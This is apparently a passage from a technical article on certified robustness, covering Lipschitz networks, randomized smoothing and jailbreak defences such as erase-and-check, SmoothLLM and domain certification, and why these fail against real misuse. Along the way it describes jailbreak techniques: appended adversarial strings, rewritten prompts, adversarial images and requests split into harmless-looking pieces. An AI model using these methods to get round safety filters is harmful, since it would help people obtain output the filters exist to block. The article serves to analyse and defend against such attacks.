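The constraint also lowered accuracy on held-out SST-2 sentences from 86–89% to 63–67%, where always giving the same answer would score about 56%. But the same kind of network certified none of the sentences without the constraint, and each certificate took less than 0.02 seconds to compute.

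These networks had a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why their method doesn't extend to transformers, the architecture of modern language models. Changing one character can alter how a transformer's tokenizer groups characters into tokens, so the method would have to bound that step too, and the attention layers are a bigger obstacle.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

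An attention layer combines information from different tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The weight of token j in the output for token i is proportional to exp(q_i·k_j/√d), where q_i is the query of i, k_j is the key of j and d is the dimension of these vectors. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

The trouble comes from multiplying queries by keys, since both depend on the input. Suppose each token is a single number, which serves as its own query, key and value, and take the three tokens t, s and −s. The output for the first token is

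[t·exp(t²) + s·exp(ts) − s·exp(−ts)] / [exp(t²) + exp(ts) + exp(−ts)]

At t = 0, the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The output's slope with respect to t at this point is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, the slope has no finite bound across all inputs.

If the inputs have a limited size, the slope is finite. Researchers have derived several such local bounds on the slope, but Luo and colleagues note that these bounds grow with input size and sequence length.

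*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proposes replacing the product with a squared distance, so that the weight is proportional to exp(−‖q_i − k_j‖²/√d). In the example, the first token would then give the tokens at distance 10 a weight of only e⁻¹⁰⁰ relative to its own, so they would have almost no effect on the output. This version is Lipschitz if queries and keys use the same weight matrix, which makes the model less flexible. Brau and colleagues point out that the bound also gets worse as the text gets longer. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, instead compares the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths. It also has to replace the usual normalization layers, which amplify differences without limit when a token's values are nearly equal.

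### Training transformers under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured what such a constraint costs. They divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz (after a further factor of 1/3) as long as the vectors stay below a fixed size. They removed the normalization layers, replaced each residual connection with a weighted average, and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text:

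| Cap on the weight norms | Lipschitz bound for the network | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 39.4% |

The model in the third row also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. A LipsFormer trained for comparison reached 30.1% with a bound of 10¹³⁰.

With a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of around 10⁻²⁶³. The bound must be quite loose, because the model operated far from the worst case in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

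Even the bound of 10 is weak for text. It measures an input change by the token whose vector moves most. Replacing one token can move its vector by up to 2 in Newhouse and colleagues' units, so the outputs could move by up to 20. Small models did better. One with about 2 million parameters had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of a Shakespeare text correctly. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for keeping training stable.

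### Voting over fragments

Randomized smoothing avoids both obstacles because it treats the model as a black box. For text, the noise consists of hiding tokens. The base classifier labels many random fragments of the text, and the system takes a vote over those labels, much like the image method that hides most pixels.

Suppose the text has N tokens, each fragment keeps k of them at random, and the attacker substitutes r. The probability that a fragment contains none of the altered tokens is

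ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. On such a fragment, the base classifier sees the same tokens as it would have seen in the original, so it gives the same answer. Only the other fragments can change their votes, and each class's share therefore moves by at most 1 − ρ.

For a text of 100 tokens and fragments of 10:

- With 3 substitutions, ρ = (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 0.73. The vote can shift by at most 0.27, so a class with 78% of the votes keeps its majority.
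- With 20 substitutions, ρ is about 0.10 and the vote can shift by 0.90. Even a unanimous vote could fall to 10%.

The limit for a unanimous vote is six substitutions. This calculation must hold for any base classifier, including one that changes its answer whenever its input contains an altered token.

The vote can certify a prediction only if each fragment hides more than half of the text. If a fragment keeps k of the N tokens, a single altered token appears in it with probability k/N. When that probability is one half or more, one substitution could overturn even a unanimous vote.

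### Deleting words

Masking leaves a gap where each hidden token was, so it doesn't cover insertions, which shift everything after them. Deleting the words and closing the gaps does, because texts of different lengths can then leave the same fragment. Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability 0.9, and class A gets 95% of the votes. The noise deletes any particular three words with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and three edits by an attacker have these effects at worst:

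- Insertions: in 73% of the fragments the noise removes all three new words, and those fragments vote as before. A keeps at least 0.73 × 95%, or 69%.
- Substitutions: up to 27% of the votes can change, so A keeps at least 68%.
- Deletions: the shortened text leaves the fragments that the original leaves when the noise deletes those three words. Even if all 5% of the votes against A come from those fragments, they make up 5/73 of them, so A keeps at least 93%.

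Substitutions are the most damaging edits. With a unanimous vote, deleting 90% of the words can certify a prediction against at most six substitutions, deleting 95% against at most 13, and deleting 99% against at most 68.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense. Huang and colleagues therefore raise the deletion rate with length, so that fragments of longer texts contain about the same number of words on average. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts words also changes the deletion rate. For each radius, their program bounds the vote under the new rate for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, assuming the worst possible base classifier. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of words kept for texts of different lengths.

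They tested both on RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. The radii count words, and a misclassified text has a radius of zero.

| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | AdaptDel: accuracy | AdaptDel: mean radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy | AdaptDel+: mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
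| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 | 95.1% | 10.69 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 | 96.9% | 12.35 |

A tenth of the words is usually enough to recognise spam, but not to tell a four-star review from a five-star one. The SpamAssassin emails average 228 words, so even the largest radius covers changes to only about 5% of the text. Certification used 5,000 passes and took two to four seconds per text. Huang and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of error for each certificate, whereas image papers usually allow 0.1%.

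A certified radius in words can be converted into one in characters. Changing a character usually alters one word, but adding or removing a space can split or join words, which counts as two word edits. A radius of 12 words therefore covers any six character edits, while LipsLev certified few texts against even two character edits. RoBERTa is also far more accurate than LipsLev's small networks, so smoothing is much the better choice for text classification unless speed matters most.

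### Erase-and-check

A chatbot outputs text rather than a class label, so defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse) first sort its outputs into two classes, refusing and complying. Researchers can then try to certify that the system will still refuse a harmful request after an attacker has altered it.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels prompts harmful or harmless. If the attacker may add up to d tokens at the end of a request, the procedure is:

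1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and repeat this until d tokens are gone.
3. Refuse if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If the attacker added at most d tokens and left the original request intact word for word, one of the versions is that request. If the filter flags the request on its own, the system is guaranteed to refuse it with the addition too, whichever tokens the attacker chose.

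Certifying a prompt against up to d tokens added at the end takes only d + 1 checks, but allowing them anywhere takes far more. A 100-token prompt that may include up to three added tokens anywhere has 166,751 versions to check, and one that may include up to 20 has more than 10²⁰.

The filter may also flag harmless requests. Erasing the last two words of "How do I kill a frozen process" leaves "How do I kill a", which may look harmful. Each additional check is another chance of a false alarm, so a larger d makes the chatbot less useful.

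### Stratified ablation

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply the token-hiding vote to Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their system always keeps the operator's instructions and the chat format, and hides a random part of the user's message by blocking attention to it. They also fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from fragments. They aim to guarantee that substituting up to R tokens in the message cannot change the decision to refuse, provided the attacker cannot alter the operator's part of the prompt.

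With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14 to 15 tokens. This can't be right, because one substituted token would appear in 70% of the fragments and could overturn even a unanimous vote. The theorem mistakenly requires the leading class to be ahead by more than 1 − 2ρ, while the last line of its proof requires 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by 1. Even under the mistaken condition, the certified radius could be at most seven tokens with the 100,000 votes they used.

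The table compares their reported radii with the largest radii any vote could certify. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest valid radius | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

A correct certificate is therefore possible only at settings where the model answers ordinary questions badly. A system might avoid this by using the vote on fragments only to decide whether to refuse, then answering the full prompt. The proof also compares texts position by position, so it covers substitutions but not the insertions that Cheng and colleagues include in their threat model.

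The attack tests don't depend on the theorem, and they are evidence only of empirical robustness. When 70% of the tokens were kept, the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends a computed string to the request, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

### SmoothLLM's assumption about attacks

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) devotes a chapter to SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence that is the usual baseline for later systems. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, replaces a random share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. It returns one of the refusals if most of the responses are refusals, and one of the other responses otherwise.

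SmoothLLM has a certificate, but its proof assumes that the attacker's added string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least k of the string's characters have changed. Cohen and colleagues' proof for randomized smoothing assumes nothing about the base classifier. Given k-instability, the SmoothLLM proof calculates the probability that the random replacements will change at least k of the string's characters.

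Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, give an example in which a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character attack string, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 of the prompt's characters at random in each copy. On average, 10 of the replacements fall in the attack string. If the attack is assumed to fail whenever at least six characters of its string are replaced (k = 6), it fails in 97.8% of the copies, and a vote over ten copies blocks it almost every time.

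This certificate has no radius, because k measures how much random damage an attack can withstand before it fails, rather than how much the attacker may change. With k fixed, a longer attack string raises the guaranteed probability because more of the random replacements fall within it.

SmoothLLM needs the assumption at the settings it uses. Each copy leaves 90% of the characters in place, so if the base model's output depended on one particular character, changing that character could change the output on about 90% of the copies. Without an assumption about the model or the attack, the vote therefore cannot certify robustness to even one changed character. Hiding much more of the text would fix this but make most prompts unreadable.

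### How attack success falls

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They damaged successful attack strings by varying amounts and measured how often they still worked. Success fell gradually instead of dropping to zero at some k. For GCG attacks on Llama 2 with randomly placed replacements, the success rate after k changed characters was roughly

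0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives about 4.4% at k = 6 and never falls below 1.3%. On this evidence, no value of k satisfies the original assumption.

They replace it with the weaker condition that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. The guaranteed chance that one copy defeats the attack is then multiplied by 1 − ε. In the example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, that chance falls from 97.8% to 92.9%, and ten copies still block the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

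The new assumption is more realistic, but ε comes from measurements on known attacks. When SmoothLLM replaces one continuous stretch of characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted curve levels off at 4.3%. Getting below 5% would take 28 changed characters, more than the 24 that SmoothLLM replaces in the example.

The fitted curve also shows only average success rates. A rate of 5% could mean that every attack string works on 5% of its damaged copies, in which case voting nearly eliminates the risk. It could also mean that 5% of the strings work on every copy, in which case voting doesn't help at all. The certificate requires the first case, but the curve cannot distinguish the two, and an attacker would look for strings that work on every copy. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

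### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step to SmoothLLM. After damaging each copy, the system rewrites it, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or summarising it, so that the language model receives normal text. If the model complies with most copies, the system answers the original prompt. The idea comes from the denoisers used in smoothing for images.

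The guarantee concerns α, the probability that the model refuses a single repaired copy. With N copies, the system refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

For ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.89 with ten copies, but only 0.62 with 100. This standard result about averages of random votes shows how voting amplifies a tendency to refuse. It doesn't show that a given harmful prompt has a high enough α, and it gives no guarantee for changes of any particular length.

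Lin and colleagues try to relate α to q, the share of the text that the system damages, by writing α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq and calling L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, while this inequality requires α to rise by at least Lq. The inequality is therefore an assumption about how attacks fail, similar to SmoothLLM's.

In practice, the repair step makes the defence much less burdensome for ordinary users. The table gives results for Vicuna. GCG appends a string to the request, while PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo rewrite it in ordinary language. The last column is the share of harmless instructions the model followed correctly.

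| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM each halved the number of instructions that Vicuna followed, while disrupt-and-rectify smoothing reduced it only slightly. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds with one. All three defences did worst against AutoDAN-Turbo. Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't apply to attacks like this, which rewrite the prompt, because the erased versions of a rewritten prompt may not contain the original request.

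When Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to the defence, its success rate against disrupt-and-rectify smoothing rose only from 20% to 22%. They didn't try gradient-based adaptive attacks, reasoning that the repair step has no derivative. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke image defences with non-differentiable steps by replacing those steps with smooth approximations. The language models Lin and colleagues tested are small or several generations old, so these success rates may not carry over to current chatbots.

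## Why the guarantee does not cover misuse of language models

A norm-ball certificate proves that an answer stays the same when someone changes the input slightly. People who misuse a language model seldom need to change an input slightly, because they write the input themselves. To prevent misuse, the guarantee would need four conditions:

1. There is a trusted starting input, which the attacker then alters.
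2. There is a distance under which small changes keep the input's meaning.
3. The system chooses from a finite set of answers, and an unchanged answer is a safe one.
4. The attacker stays inside the ball.

A classifier that reads traffic signs comes fairly close to meeting the four conditions. The camera is pointed at a real sign, a small l2 change leaves the sign recognisable, and the classifier picks its answer from a short list. Only the fourth condition is seriously in doubt, whereas a chatbot that someone wants to misuse meets none of them.

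### No trusted starting input

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A malicious user types the prompt and has nobody to hide it from. A malicious third party plants instructions in something an honest user's assistant will read, such as an email, and may have to keep them inconspicuous. Only the third party's attack has anything like a trusted starting input, the honest user's request, and even then the attacker may have written the whole email.

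When the user is the attacker, the system can still compute a certificate for the prompt it receives, but the ball is centred on the attacker's text. If the prompt is a harmful request and the model complies, a certificate with a radius of five edits proves that the model would also comply with every version within five edits of that prompt. This is a language-model example of Cullen and colleagues' point that wrong answers can have certificates too.

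Cheng and colleagues' setup for their jailbreak defence has the same problem. Their attacker starts from a benign prompt and alters it until the model produces something harmful. A good system complies with the benign prompt, so a certificate for up to R changed tokens would mean it also complies with every harmful prompt within R changes. The guarantee helps only if the starting prompt is harmful and the system already refuses it.

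### Edits and meaning

Consider the question "Can adults take aspirin?", to which the answer is usually yes. Two other questions show how badly edit distance tracks meaning:

- "Can infants take aspirin?" differs by one word, and the right answer is no.
- "Is acetylsalicylic acid safe for grown-ups?" asks the same thing as the original but shares no words with it. Getting there takes six edits, four substitutions and two insertions.

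A ball must have a radius of six word edits to contain the paraphrase. Every text of up to six words, including "What is the capital of France?", is within six edits of a four-word question, so a system certified at that radius would have to give all of these texts the same answer. Even at a radius of one edit, the system would give the wrong answer to the question about infants.

A safety filter has an easier job because it only has to label prompts safe or unsafe, and all of these questions are safe. But *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing one or two tokens of an unsafe prompt is often enough to switch the filter's decision.

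One could instead measure distance by meaning, but a measure that always matched people's judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, as is also the case for images.

### Unchanged answers that are not safe

The label "comply" covers a wide range of texts. When Carlini and colleagues asked a model for a vile letter to a neighbour, it wrote a stiff but polite complaint. After they added an adversarial image, the same request produced a page of abuse. The model complied both times, so a certificate for the label "comply" would have held even though only the second letter was harmful.

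Harm may also come from a combination of answers that each seem harmless. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attackers who split malicious work into small, innocent-looking requests and claimed to be security researchers running authorised tests. A certificate for each answer would have shown only that slightly different wording produced the same innocent-looking help. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite work in which manipulating a model over several conversational turns raised the success rate of attacks by up to 32 percentage points, but their own certificate covers only a single prompt.

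### What people ask for when they misuse a model

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe a great deal of misuse that consists of ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose operators asked ChatGPT for advertising copy, help with a website and translations between supervisors and staff. Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and most often asked for translations of messages to and from its victims. An honest company might send the same requests, so their text often contains no reason to refuse them.

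The same report shows that an attacker need not depend on one prompt or one model. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that such groups were adding AI to their existing methods and increasingly using several models. Certification might have made ChatGPT's first refusal more reliable, but it would not have affected the other models.

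The largest cases have moved even further from a single question and answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In most of the hacking operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse by March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate the work, not in technical skill. It is hard to say what counts as the "input" in such an operation, let alone what counts as a small change to it.

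This evidence is limited because the companies are reporting on their own customers and can describe only what they caught, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. We can't tell from these reports how often attackers use the computed strings that text certificates target, but the reports do show that serious misuse happens without such strings.

### Pictures as input

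The guarantee's conditions do partly hold for images, which many language models now accept. Suppose a third party slightly alters a photograph that someone else's assistant will process. There is an original photograph, l2 distance is a reasonable measure of small changes to it, and the attacker may want the altered version to look normal. Recorded sound is also a list of numbers, so the same proofs could apply to it.

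Carlini and colleagues used PGD to adjust an image until the model began its reply with an abusive phrase they had chosen in advance. The attack succeeded every time on the four open systems they tested, with average l2 changes of 0.86 to 3.91. Text attacks were much weaker at the time. With 30 tokens to work with, the better of two methods succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid abuse. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak, so they built test cases in which a brute-force search had already found a working prompt. The better method solved only 11% of them.

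In their image attack, Carlini and colleagues started from random static and set no effective limit on how much they changed it. They measured the size of the change only to show how easy the attack was, and remarked that an attacker has no inherent reason to keep it small. A certificate for images close to an ordinary photograph is therefore useful only against the third party, since a malicious user can submit static instead.

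Small changes to a picture still work as attacks on models with standard image encoders, the networks that convert pictures into input for a language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested several encoders in LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The caption score measures agreement with captions that people wrote, and the question score is the percentage of questions about a picture that the model answered correctly.

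| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Adversarially trained on web-scale pictures and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language model too | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

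The encoder has to be robust first. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to the version with standard CLIP, its clean caption score fell to 54.8 and its score under attack stayed at zero. The better encoders also made the model produce much less toxic text when an attacker paired an altered image with a harmful request.

These figures measure only empirical robustness. LLaVA is also an old and small model, although the altered pictures that fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that newer assistants share the weakness. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each picture brought the standard model up to about the level of the robust ones, even when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over it. They say that this result does not extend to an attacker who has full access and adapts to the defence. The method resembles randomized smoothing but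 omits the vote, so it provides no certificate. A vote over free-form captions would be hard to hold, since each noisy copy may produce a differently worded caption.

### Filters for known harmful inputs

A filter solves the wording problem because its only outputs are "safe" and "unsafe". With a filter, the ball can also sensibly be centred on an input already known to be harmful. The attacker then has to disguise that input, and a certificate can limit which disguises work. Erase-and-check used this idea for added text, and Delattre and colleagues' hybrid smoothing extends it to text and images together.

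The test used memes in which the picture and the words are each harmless but the combination is hateful. The filter was LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a picture and prompt as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. The attacker may append up to d tokens to the text and change the picture by an l2 distance of up to ε. For each vote, smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the picture and replaces each appended token with a random one 25% of the time.

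Separate certificates for the text and the picture would not be enough. If altering the picture or the text alone can each lower the "unsafe" vote from 90% to 60%, altering both might lower it to 30%. Hybrid smoothing therefore calculates its guarantee for the worst base classifier against both changes at once. As in the proof for images, it ranks the noisy copies by the ratio of their probability with the attack to their probability without it. Here, that ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the picture's.

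Delattre and colleagues kept the 100 of 400 memes for which at least one method could certify something. On these, the hybrid certificate covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens. With one appended token, it also covered an average picture change of 3.76. It certified almost nothing beyond four appended tokens, while the attackers in Carlini and colleagues' text experiments had 30. If the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average falls to 0.33 tokens, so the guarantee does not cover even one substitution for most of these memes.

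The picture radius looks large compared with those in the image benchmarks, at least partly because the filter uses a different voting rule. It labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies are classified as unsafe. A meme with half its copies classified as unsafe would have no certified radius under a majority vote, but under this rule it has a radius of 3.9σ for changes to the picture alone. The drawback is that the filter must also block a harmless picture and prompt if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 is classified as unsafe. Each full certificate took about 500 seconds on an H100.

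The guarantee covers only balls around harmful inputs that somebody has already collected. This helps against people who copy a known harmful prompt and attach a computed string to it. A request rewritten in new words falls outside all the balls, as does a scammer's request for a translation, which is not close to any of the collected inputs.

### Domain certification

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) limits the probability that a chatbot with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions, gives an off-topic answer. The limit does not rely on a norm ball and applies to every prompt, including adversarial ones.

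Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is the main language model. G, the guide, is a much smaller model that has trained only on on-topic text and never sees the user's prompt. Write L(y|x) for the probability that L answers prompt x with the text y, and G(y) for the probability that the guide would write y unprompted. The procedure is:

1. L proposes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system accepts y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, where the operator chooses k.
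3. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all. If every answer fails, the system declines to respond.

The proof takes only two steps. An answer can pass only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y). The left side is the chance that L proposes it on any one try, so over T tries the chance that the system returns y is at most

T·2^(kN)·G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear in this expression. A jailbreak can make L likely to give an off-topic answer, but it doesn't change the guide's score for that answer, so the test rejects it.

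With k = 3, T = 1 and an answer of 20 tokens, if the guide gives the tokens of an off-topic answer an average probability of 0.01, the bound is (8 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²². If it gives the tokens of an on-topic answer an average probability of 0.2, the bound is above 1 and doesn't restrict the answer, as the operator wants.

Emde and colleagues tried this on Shakespeare, computer news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. Tighter limits reduce accuracy. Without the guide, the medical system, built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.4% on a standard test. Requiring a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic text in the test collection lowered this to 66.7%, and requiring 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7%.

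This guarantee holds against unlimited attackers, and no other language-model guarantee described here is nearly as strong. But it limits the probability of each individual answer, not the total probability of all off-topic answers. At ten requests a second, a bound of 10⁻⁹ means that a given forbidden answer should appear less than once every three years on average. There are far more than a thousand ways to explain tax fraud, and even a thousand answers with that bound could together appear 315 times a year.

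The bounds for all off-topic answers of N tokens add up to T·2^(kN) times the probability that the guide writes one of them. In the example above, this total is below 1 only if the guide goes off topic less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts, a rate too low to confirm by testing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list the off-topic answers or compute the total. They report the worst bound in a finite collection instead.

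The guide also scores an answer without its question. "Once a year" is a fine reply when a tax chatbot is asked how often to file returns, but it would also pass as a reply about how often to shower. The guide is also a weak model and may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite. A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose uses the same vocabulary as one that recommends a safe dose, so both answers may well pass the test. Emde and colleagues say that VALID is probably incapable of aligning a model "rather than shushing it". A general-purpose assistant also has no narrow topic to keep to.

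### Impossible goals and missing definitions

Some of these failures would remain even with unlimited computing power. If changing one word changes the right answer, a correct system has to change its answer too, so no valid certificate can cover that change. A defence that sees only the text also cannot distinguish a scammer's translation request from an honest customer's request in the same words. An operator can use other information, such as an account's history. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automatic safeguards and human investigation, which provide no formal proof.

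Other failures come from the lack of a precise definition of what is forbidden. With such a definition, a guarantee for every prompt can be trivial. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a word from a list. By that measure, a program that blocks every output containing a listed word would have stopped all of their attacks, without needing a norm ball. But it would also have allowed a plan for a murder that used none of the listed words. Similarly, VALID gives an exact guarantee about the guide's probabilities, but these are only loosely related to what the operator cares about.

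An operator with a program that always recognised harmful text could run it on every answer. The hard part is specifying what the program should compute, because the harm a text does depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. Better proofs about small changes to the input don't help to specify this.

Narrower rules are easier to write down. "This assistant never sends the user's files to an unknown address" is precise enough for an ordinary program around the model to enforce, whatever the prompt contains. Delattre and colleagues cite work on controls of this kind for AI agents. A rule could also cover a whole conversation instead of one answer, but not a job that someone has divided among several companies' models, because none of those companies sees all the pieces.
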